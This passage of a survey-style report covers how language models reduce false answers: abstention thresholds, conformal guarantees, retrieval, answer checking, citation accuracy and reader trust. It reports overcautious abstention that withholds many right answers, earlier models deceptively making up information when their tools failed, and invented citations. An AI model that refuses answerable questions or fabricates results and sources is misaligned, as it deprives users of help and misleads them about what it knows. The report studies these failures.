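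The selector learned to rank answers better, raising AUROC from 78% to 85%. More labelled answers alone did not improve utility, which stayed the same when Terven and colleagues used the selector's 8,000 training answers only to rescale the P(True) scores.

Reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain. The researchers tried comparing more responses at once, training on each question at several thresholds, and making the reward depend on the threshold. Each change helped on average, but the results varied so much between runs that none of the improvements was statistically reliable. For instance, making the reward depend on the threshold raised utility in two runs and lowered it in the third. All four versions did far better than the prompt alone, but none matched the calibrated filter on TriviaQA.

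One reason may be that the penalty often had no influence on learning. If every response to a question gives an answer and none says "I don't know", raising the threshold lowers every reward by the same amount. The gaps between the rewards don't change, so the model learns nothing about the higher penalty for errors. The experiment was also small, with 504 training questions for reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence of what a large company could achieve.

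On NQ-Open, the selector scored higher than the P(True) filter but lower than a system that always abstains. At a threshold of 0.65, only 54% of its answers were right, because its probabilities were calibrated on TriviaQA and were too high for the new questions. It was still better than the original model at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 79% compared with 65%.

The grading program accepted only exact matches with the reference answers, and a review of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that it had marked wrong. Correcting these left the TriviaQA result almost unchanged and raised the selector's utility on NQ-Open to −0.004, with a margin of error that includes zero. The review covered only a small part of the responses, so on NQ-Open the selector may have been slightly better or slightly worse than not answering at all.

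### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal methods choose the threshold with a mathematical guarantee, though the guarantee is easy to misread. They calculate the model's confidence in each of its answers to a set of calibration questions with known answers, then use the results to set the threshold.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) introduced a version that, according to *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024), keeps the hallucination rate below a chosen limit. This rate is the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, whereas selective risk counts only the questions the system answers. With a limit of 5%, a system that answers only 10% of questions could get half of them wrong and still stay within the limit.

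Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, wanted a guarantee about the answers that users actually see. The operator picks the minimum coverage, 1 − α, and the method then gives a lower bound on the share of answers that are right:

share right ≥ (1 − β) ÷ (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

In this bound, n is the number of calibration questions, c is the number the model got right, and 1 − β is roughly the share of those right answers that pass the threshold. Suppose the model gets 500 of 1,000 calibration questions right and the operator asks for 40% coverage. If 68% of the right answers pass, the bound is 0.68 ÷ 0.401 × 0.5, or about 85%. This nearly equals the accuracy of the 400 calibration answers that pass, 340 of which are right.

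The operator can choose the coverage but can't simply demand 95% accuracy, because the bound depends on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Over six sets of questions, Xu and colleagues' best method got 75% of its answers right on average. Their proof also treats c/n as the exact probability that a new answer is right, but c/n is an estimate, and a rough one if the calibration set is small.

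All such guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning roughly that the new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. Moving from TriviaQA to NQ-Open breaks this assumption. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that changing the model's run settings can also break it, even if the questions stay the same. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so a system could meet it while doing very badly on medicine, as long as it did well enough on everything else.

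*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies methods that use feedback as questions arrive, and tests them on streams that switch between Natural Questions and TriviaQA. A public chatbot rarely receives feedback on whether its answer was right, so such methods would be hard to use there.

### The cost of refusing

A system that abstains when it is unsure gives fewer wrong answers, but it also withholds some right ones. The number of right answers worth losing to prevent one error depends on the confidence threshold for answering. At a threshold of 75%, it is up to three.

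Gao and colleagues report both good and bad trade-offs between losing right answers and preventing wrong ones. On biomedical questions, training Llama 3.1 8B with TruthRL's rewards lost 16.8 right answers per hundred questions and prevented 39.9 wrong ones, or about 0.4 right answers lost for each error prevented. On multiple-choice science questions, R-Tuning made the same model abstain 87.8% of the time and reduced its accuracy from 81.7% to 10.3%. It lost more than four right answers for each error prevented, which is too many even at a threshold of 75%.

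Some current models abstain often. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, with "I abstain from answering" as one of the options. When the right answer was among the options, the abstention rate ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 abstained 36% of the time. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average.

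Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right option is present, which is too strict because a model may not know which option is right. Their figures imply that Astra answered about 34% of these questions correctly and 3% wrongly, while Terra answered about 52% correctly and 48% wrongly. Astra gave up some right answers but avoided nearly all the errors. If wrong answers were subtracted from right ones, Astra would score about 31 and Terra about 4. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no expert reviewed them, so some of the apparent errors may be faults in the test.

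Open-book answering provides a clearer case of excessive caution. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two models fine-tuned with Trust-Align, a method for improving abstention. They correctly declined about 90% of the unanswerable questions, up from 36% and 57%, but attempted only about 43% of the answerable ones. On those they attempted, they were about as accurate as the models they were based on (52% against 50% for the smaller model, and 57% against 61% for the larger).

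### Hedged and partial answers

A model with only moderate confidence in a date could give it, flag it as uncertain, and let the reader decide whether that is good enough. An uncertain date may be fine for settling a bet but not for filling in a legal form, and the model usually has no information about how the reader will use it. A system could use two confidence thresholds, for example abstaining below 40%, hedging between 40% and 75%, and answering plainly above 75%.

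Hedging works only if the hedges are informative. A model that adds "I'm not certain" to every answer doesn't help the reader decide which ones to check, and one that has learned a falsehood may state it without a hedge. The percentages behind the hedges need the same calibration as a filter's, and they may be wrong for unfamiliar kinds of questions, as the selector's were on NQ-Open. Readers may also ignore the hedges.

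A less precise answer is sometimes better than a hedge. Suppose a model is asked for someone's birth year ten times and answers 1962 six times and other years in the 1960s four times. All ten answers fall in the same decade, so "in the 1960s" could pass a threshold that "1962" would fail. It also has no hedge that could get lost when someone copies it.

If a question lacks the information needed to answer it, the model can say what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do this by reinforcement learning. The model became better at abstaining, explaining what it needed, and answering answerable questions correctly, though unnecessary refusals rose modestly. Explaining what is missing is useful for a question such as "Who won the final?", which doesn't identify the competition or the year. It is less helpful when the question is clear and the model doesn't know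 the answer. In that case, the most useful addition to "I don't know" is probably a suggestion of where to look.

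## Checking answers against sources and citing them

A system that can't answer from its parameters can consult a source instead of abstaining. It can retrieve documents before it answers, draft an answer and then check and revise it, or attach citations and leave the checking to the reader. Many products combine these safeguards, but each can fail separately. A citation can be useless even when the answer is correct, and a working link to a respectable website doesn't guarantee that the answer is true.

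In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) give an example of a model that searched the web and still answered falsely. They told GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Chriss had held the job, but Enrique Lores became chief executive on 1 March, after Luna's training data ended. Luna searched the web, answered yes and cited PayPal's website.

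### Retrieving documents before answering

Retrieval should have corrected this answer in four steps:

1. The model writes a search query, such as "PayPal CEO".
2. A search engine returns a list of pages, each with a short extract called a snippet.
3. The model opens the most promising pages, and a program adds their text to the model's input.
4. The model generates its answer from an input that now contains a sentence naming Lores, which makes "Lores" a much more probable continuation.

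The parameters stay the same throughout, so the model would still name Chriss the next time it answered without searching. Luna skipped the third step. It ran one search, received 18 results and opened none of them.

Search usually helps a great deal. Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after the models were trained, such as footballers' clubs and companies' financial figures, so closed-book answers were likely to be out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-5-thinking's closed-book results on SimpleQA. Two accompanying charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, give the share of false claims in biographies. In *HalluHard* (2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues asked models harder questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups, and told them to cite their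 sources.

| Test | Model | Measure | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recently changed facts | GPT-5.6 Luna | Right answers | 23% | 94% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking | Right answers | 55% | 95% |
| Biographies | GPT-5-thinking | False claims | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Biographies | o3 | False claims | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| HalluHard | Claude Opus 4.5 | Failed claims | 60% | 30% |
| HalluHard | GPT-5.2-thinking | Failed claims | 54% | 38% |

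The 94% excludes questions on which Luna abstained. The SimpleQA figure with search comes from Fan and colleagues, who note that about 3% of the reference answers are probably wrong, so 95% is close to the maximum. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools. For short questions whose answers are on the web, retrieval prevents most false answers.

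The HalluHard figures are not comparable with the others because a claim fails if its reference is wrong or the source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. In programming, a whole response fails if it contains an invented package or function. Search did not help on every subject. It cut Claude's failure rate on research questions from 84% to 30%, but GPT-5.2-thinking's failure rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%.

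Questions that require several searches are also harder. In the search section of Google's FACTS suite, for example, a model must find the month in which European regulators gave a special designation to a drug identified only by its database number. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the best score that Cheng and colleagues reported in December 2025, answered 84% of the questions correctly, abstained on 4% and got about 12% wrong.

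### Errors that search introduces

A search engine can return poor sources. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, while neither site appeared in Claude's results. The ten most frequent websites supplied 21% of ChatGPT's results in real conversations and 32% of Grok's. Both sites contain plenty of accurate information, but a model can also repeat a mistaken forum post as its own answer.

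The model may also fail to read the pages it finds. In normal use, Luna opened no page in 54% of the cases where it searched. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-weight setups identical search results. When the models relied on snippets alone, 6.4% of their answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when they opened and cited a page. For sports, the open-weight models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%.

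Models might skip reading more often on questions that are hard for other reasons, so Walters and colleagues also put the relevant Wikipedia page into the prompt. Gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page itself, and none when the page was in the prompt. The smaller Qwen3-8b still endorsed 8 of 49, down from 16.

Some models give an outdated answer even when the right page is in their input. To see how this happens, Walters and colleagues tracked how strongly Qwen3-8b favoured a footballer's old and new clubs at each layer. When the model answered wrongly, it favoured the new club in some of the upper layers but the old one at the end. The prompts also contained a sentence naming the old club, so some of the preference for it may have come from that sentence rather than from the model's parameters.

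Sometimes a model has no source to check. OpenAI disabled its models' browsing tool or made it return error codes, then asked questions that required it. Earlier models had tended to make up the missing information in this situation. OpenAI classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% for GPT-5-thinking, which it had rewarded for admitting that it could not complete a task.

### Models trained without names

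If a model's stored facts compete with retrieved ones, one remedy is to have it store fewer. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (July 2026), Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues tried this by using a program to replace the names of people, places, organisations and so on in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each name kept the same placeholder throughout a document. A model trained on this text can learn that companies have chief executives but has little chance to learn who runs PayPal. When someone asks a question, the program replaces the names in the question and in any documents, then restores them in the answer.

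The researchers trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether their training text contained the names. The table shows results for a pair with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. LAMA is a collection of simple facts.

| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, closed-book, right | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| LAMA with supplied text, right | 36.6% | 42.4% |
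| TriviaQA with retrieved passages, score | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| TriviaQA with retrieved passages, abstained | 10% | 17% |
| TriviaQA with optional search, unsupported answers | 18.7% | 11.4% |

The knowledgeless model had lost almost all its ability to answer from memory, but it made better use of documents. When it could choose whether to search, it also searched more often, for 49% of TriviaQA questions compared with 38%. Other ways of altering the training text, such as hiding random words, brought much smaller gains, so removing names in particular seems to matter.

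These models are tiny by commercial standards, and the researchers trained each one further on every test. Some of the scores are also hard to reconcile. On Natural Questions, the knowledgeless model scored 28.0 when given the relevant text and 44.9 when given passages found by a search program. One would expect the relevant text to produce the higher score, so the two tests probably used different measures, and it is safer to compare models only within each test. Nobody has yet shown that a large model trained this way would keep its other abilities.

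Such a model would also depend entirely on its sources. It would have no outdated memory of Chriss, but if it retrieved only an old article naming him, it would have no stored knowledge to check the article against.

### Checking and revising a draft

A system can also let the model answer first and look for evidence afterwards. RARR, a system from 2022, established the usual procedure. Given the draft "Alex Chriss is PayPal's chief executive", it would work like this:

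1. A language model writes questions that cover the claims in the draft, such as "Who is the chief executive of PayPal?"
2. A program searches the web for each question and selects relevant passages.
3. The model compares each passage with the draft and determines whether they agree.
4. If a passage names Lores, the model changes the name in the draft and keeps as much of the rest as it can.
5. The system lists the passages it used as evidence.

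Checking an answer after it is written has an advantage over retrieving first when the answer is long. A search for "PayPal" may find nothing about a minor claim in the fourth paragraph, while RARR writes a question about that specific claim. But RARR can correct only the claims it writes questions about.

Newer checkers search more thoroughly. SAFE, from 2024, splits an answer into single claims and runs several searches for each, but it uses only snippets. The checker that Fan and colleagues built for HalluHard also opens web pages and PDF files, and it keeps searching until it has enough evidence or has searched five times. Its judgments of whether a source supported a claim matched those of human annotators 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE.

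Even 88% may be too low for automatic revision. Suppose a draft has 100 claims, 10 of them false, and the checker is wrong about 12% of the true claims and 12% of the false ones. It would reject about 9 of the false claims, but also about 11 true ones. A system that rewrote every rejected claim would alter more true claims than false ones. It could alter fewer true claims by changing a claim only when a source clearly contradicts it, but this would leave more errors in place.

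*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on detecting false statements, locating the false part and correcting it. Adding web search results made the models better at all three tasks. The weaker models gained the most, but with search they could still do worse than the best models without it. The paper attributes this to search results that are often incomplete or poorly matched to the claim, and to weaker models' trouble picking out what is useful.

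### Correcting an answer without new evidence

Checking takes much less work if the model can do it from memory. Chain-of-verification, which researchers at Meta published in 2023, has the model draft an answer, write questions to test it, answer those questions and then revise the draft. In the more effective versions, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft, which makes it less likely to repeat the draft's mistakes.

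Checking a draft by asking the model separate questions about its claims can work when the model has stored the right fact but didn't use it in the draft. A model asked to list politicians born in New York may include someone born in Boston, yet give the right birthplace when asked only about that person. The check can't catch an outdated answer about who runs PayPal if the model's training ended before the company replaced Chriss. The model will name Chriss again when asked separately, so the draft will pass.

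Reviewing an answer can also do harm, because the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let c be the number of right answers and w the number of wrong ones. If a review spoils a share s of the right answers and fixes a share f of the wrong ones, accuracy rises only when

f × w > s × c

With 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, a review that spoils 5% of the right answers loses 30, so it must fix more than 7.5% of the wrong ones to be worthwhile. For birthdays the model has never seen, a new guess after a wrong one has about a 1-in-364 chance of being right, so the review would fix about one of the 400.

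In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues tested whether models could correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally failed to improve and sometimes did worse. Some earlier reports of success had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which a real user can't do. Today's models are far better at reviewing their work, but reviewing can't supply a fact that is missing from both the parameters and the input.

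A model without new evidence can still withdraw an answer. The consistency check in the SimpleQA experiment reduced false answers in this way.

### Editing a stored fact

If developers know that a model has a fact wrong, they can try to change the parameters directly. The best-known method, ROME, dates from 2022. It treats one of the model's feed-forward layers as a memory that turns an input pattern k, here representing PayPal, into an output v that helps produce the name of its chief executive. The layer does this by multiplying k by a table of parameters, W. To replace the old output with a new one, v*, the method adds a correction to the table:

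W′ = W + (v* − Wk)uᵀ

The method sets the list of numbers u so that uᵀk = 1 and the outputs for other inputs change as little as possible. The edited layer then gives W′k = Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*, exactly the desired output.

An edit of this kind can make the model answer "Lores" to several wordings of the question, but it doesn't reliably change everything that follows from the new fact. PayPal owns Venmo, yet the edited model may still name Chriss when asked who runs the company that owns Venmo. It may also answer HP, Lores's previous employer, when asked which company he runs, because models can store the two directions of a fact separately. Roi Cohen and others tested such consequences in 2023 and found that editing methods often failed to make consistent changes, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

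Stating the fact in the prompt is in effect retrieval, so editing has little advantage when a search is possible. Editing may be useful for a model that has to work offline, or for a falsehood that many users ask about. But someone must first notice the error and find the right answer, so editing does nothing for the many errors nobody has reported.

### Two tests for citations

With a citation, the reader can do the checking. In the PayPal example, the system would draft its answer, attach a link to a page about the company's leadership, and rely on the reader to open it. How useful this is depends on two things that researchers measure separately:

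- Citation recall asks whether each claim has support. It is the share of claims that the cited sources support.
- Citation precision asks whether each citation does its job. It is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims and cites one source for each of eight, and six of those citations support their claims. Its citation recall, the share of claims supported by citations, is 60%. Its citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims, is 75%. If the answer cited a source only for its safest claim, its precision could be 100% while its recall was 10%. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues measured both for four AI search engines. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence.

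Amani and colleagues provide more recent results on the first test from their analysis of conversations and experiments. They split responses into single claims and had language models compare each claim with the pages. The citation directly after a claim was the most common source of support, at 30 to 46%. Other claims were supported by a citation elsewhere in the response or by a page the model had retrieved but never cited. Uncited pages supported 14 to 53% of claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, so a reader who checked only the links would wrongly conclude that these claims had no source.

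At least 15 to 20% of claims matched none of the pages, cited or uncited. These claims probably came from the model's parameters, and they were less reliable. On ChatGPT, their average factuality rating was 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims that the nearest citation supported. An answer with links can therefore contain closed-book claims that look just like the sourced ones.

The second test comes from *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), in which 14 models researched questions on the web and wrote reports with citations. The researchers checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the text. The table shows five of the models.

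| Model | Link works | Right topic | Supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only checks that a link works or glances at the page's title will learn little about whether the page supports the claim.

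More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

The method may account for part of the low support. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation was not meant to cover. A language model made the final judgments and counted uncertain cases as unsupportive.

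Other studies give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search supported their claims. Walters and colleagues counted only citations that contradicted the answer, and found them in 1.0% of Luna's graded answers and 9.4% of Qwen3-8b's when all the models had the same search results. These studies used different questions and models, but the different definitions alone would produce a large gap, because a page that doesn't mention a claim fails to support it without contradicting it.

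### Invented references and real ones that do not fit

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, or because it exists but doesn't support the claim. Fan and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. Those questions must have answers that do not change over time, but someone who only looked up the title would miss the error because the paper is real.

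HalluHard measured both kinds of failure on research questions. The figures are shares of the claims checked, and a claim can fail in both ways.

| Model | Wrong reference | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

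Search removed most of the wrong references, because a model can copy a page's details from its search results. It helped less with the other problem. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. They also found that 3 to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation, so asking a follow-up question is a poor way to check a reference.

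In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in June 2025 to write six literature reviews about mental health, each with at least 20 references. Two were about major depression, two about binge eating disorder and two about body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance. In each pair, one review was a general overview and the other covered digital treatments. The researchers looked for every reference in Google Scholar and other databases, and searched the journals themselves before concluding that an article did not exist.

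Of the 176 references, 35 (20%) were invented. Another 64 were real but had at least one error, such as a wrong year or page number, and 77 (44%) were entirely correct. The results depended on the subject:

| Subject | Invented | Real references with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

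Depression is by far the best known and most studied of the three disorders, so the pattern is consistent with models reproducing familiar references more reliably. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o also invented a larger share of references in the specialised review (46%) than in the general one (17%). But it wrote only one review for each prompt, and a second attempt could have given quite different numbers.

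GPT-4o gave a digital object identifier, the permanent code that leads to an article online, for 33 of the invented references. Twelve of the codes did not work, and the other 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects. A program that tested only whether the code worked would have accepted those 21 references.

The rate for GPT-4o was no better than the rate for GPT-4 in an earlier study. William Walters and Esther Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, checked 636 references in short papers on 42 subjects. Linardon and colleagues report that 55% of the GPT-3.5 references and 18% of the GPT-4 references in that study were invented. The two studies covered different subjects, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4. Neither result applies to systems that take their references from a search. Amani and colleagues found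 that only 1 to 2% of the links in their data were invented.

Linardon and colleagues did not check whether the real articles supported what GPT-4o wrote about them. A reader could find 44% of the references exactly as given, but the share that also supported the text could be much lower.

### What a citation leaves to the reader

A citation that passes both tests shows that the source makes the claim. The reader still has to judge whether the source is reliable and up to date, and whether other sources disagree.

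Readers can often catch an outdated answer by opening the page it cites. Walters and colleagues asked models for answers with sources. Of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers, 27 led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to up-to-date answers.

Checking a long answer takes far more work. Two postgraduates needed around ten hours to annotate about 120 claims from ten HalluHard responses, because they had to understand the academic papers first. Few chatbot users can spend that long checking an answer, and many will not open the links at all.

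The error in the PayPal answer would be hard to catch even for a reader who checked the citation. The link led to an outdated article on the company's own website, which is normally the best source for the name of its chief executive. If the article described Chriss as holding the job, it would support the claim, and its date might be the only sign that the information was out of date.

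## Whether people notice false answers

A false answer misleads a reader only if the reader believes it. Someone who knows a date will notice a wrong one, but people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they have to judge an answer by its style, how confident it sounds and any links with it. Researchers have tested how well people do this and whether warnings and other safeguards help.

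### Fluent and friendly answers

In a 2026 study, communication scientists compared a fluent chatbot with a curt one, each with and without false statements. They screened readers for knowledge of *The Lord of the Rings*, because fans could spot errors regardless of the chatbot's style. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated a fluent chatbot that gave false answers as highly as a curt one that gave correct ones.

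Readers could have noticed the errors and still produced that result. If the less accurate chatbot gained one point for fluent writing and lost one for its errors, the two chatbots would tie. Someone who picked a chatbot by its ratings could still end up with the less accurate one.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested the effect of conversational style in an online experiment with 477 people, who thought they were trying out a new health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a list and received a false answer. One such answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain that a conversational style weakens the usual prejudice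 that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments.

Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true from false or just more trusting. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used both true and false answers in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. For example, the chatbot might say that BlackRock had committed $5 billion to a fund for India in 2025, when no investment firm had. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the others had a warm one that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis.

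The warm chatbot multiplied the odds that a participant would agree with an answer by about 2.1 when the answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Because the effect on right answers was not statistically significant, Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases reliance on false answers in particular. But the two estimates are almost the same, and a simpler explanation is that people agree more with a friendly chatbot whether it is right or wrong.

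Other results are mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anderl and others in which people were worse at detecting inaccuracies in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article. In another experiment, people were slightly better at spotting hallucinations from a polite chatbot than from a neutral one.

### Reader confidence and model confidence

A model's internal confidence often helps predict whether its answer is right, but readers normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information the text conveys to readers. In their first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and from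 GPT-4o mini on short questions from TriviaQA.

The researchers compared readers' confidence with the model's own, which they calculated from its token probabilities. One measure was AUROC, which shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (50% is chance). The other was calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped answers by confidence and took the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

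calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |average confidence − share right|

If readers were 80% confident in every answer and 60% of the answers were right, the calibration error would be 20 points. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers changed the wording of the explanations.

| Measure and model | Model's own confidence | Readers, usual explanations | Readers, wording matched to model confidence |
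|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| AUROC, GPT-3.5 | 75.1% | 58.9% | 69.4% |
| AUROC, PaLM 2 | 74.6% | 60.2% | 65.2% |
| AUROC, GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 59.3% | 68.9% |

Readers given the usual explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not reliably better at it.

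Readers also tended to be overconfident, although the choice of questions may have exaggerated this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger sample of TriviaQA questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment, so a reader who expected the model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2 did about equally well on the selected questions and the full set, and people who read its answers were overconfident too.

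Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers but no better at telling which were correct. In the second experiment, 179 other people saw either a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The AUROC was 54% for long explanations and 57% for bare statements, which is no real difference. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may encourage overly convincing explanations, because the people who rate answers tend to prefer detailed ones.

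### Hedged phrasing

The explanations in the second experiment also began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence closely followed this wording, whichever model had produced the answer. But the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence, so right answers were as likely to be hedged as wrong ones, and the hedges lowered trust without helping readers find the errors.

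To see what informative hedges would do, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these ratings (last column of the table), readers were clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get good results on the same data. The improvement was smaller when averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, with an AUROC of 64.9%.

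Recognising a doubtful answer didn't help people find the right one. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants more accurate. They had been told to use only their own knowledge and the model's response, and most of them knew little about the subjects.

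Hedges are more useful when people can look things up. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and others had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine, and let them consult other sources. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, searching the web also improved accuracy, but people with access to the AI still did worse overall than those without it.

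When a chatbot expresses uncertainty, people can trust its answer less but trust the chatbot more. *Do you trust the chatbot?*, an Aalborg University study with 24 participants, found that confident wording generally made answers more credible. But some participants found the chatbot more honest when it expressed uncertainty, and one immediately lost trust when it was too assertive.

### Warnings, labels and verification buttons

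Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a similar disclaimer with 508 people who read a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information.

A warning can help people notice false answers. In an online experiment with 419 people, a warning about hallucinations lowered the perceived accuracy of passages with minor or major false statements, but did not significantly affect ratings of genuine passages. This difference matters because a warning that lowered belief in everything would make people reject true answers too. The warning may have made people read more critically, which would help only with errors they could recognise. A notice that looks the same in every conversation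 is also easy to ignore.

Labels for individual answers have had mixed results. *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* (Kellij and Kerstholt, 2025) found that showing an answer's reliability as a number or a colour did not significantly change people's trust. A good label might still change whether people believe a particular answer without changing their trust in the chatbot. Sofia Spatharioti and others found that when people researched products with a chatbot, highlighting the information the model was less confident about helped them notice errors and make better decisions. Highlighting shows readers exactly what to check, unlike a low score for the whole answer. Neither method can flag a falsehood that the model gives with high confidence.

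Liao and Sundar compared four versions of their health assistant: one with a small warning icon, one with a verification button that people had to click before continuing, one with an optional button, and one with no safeguard. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button to check whether evidence supported the answer. Nearly half of the people given the optional button clicked it.

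The people who chose to click the button may already have been suspicious, so their lower trust is weak evidence that the button reduced trust. The version with a compulsory button is a better test because everyone had to click. Neither version can show whether people would still believe a true answer after clicking, since all the answers were false.

### How often people open a source

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that users of several chatbots rarely hovered over or clicked on the chatbots' references.

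According to *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, ChatGPT had the highest rates of users hovering over references (about 22%) and clicking on them (about 12%). Users were satisfied even with answers from systems whose references were less accurate.

Yazan and colleagues recorded which pages their participants visited. The chatbot always supplied working links, but only 1% of visits to pages other than AI tools came from these links. People who wanted to check an answer mostly searched for themselves. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one page other than an AI tool for each of the six questions, and 63 never opened any.

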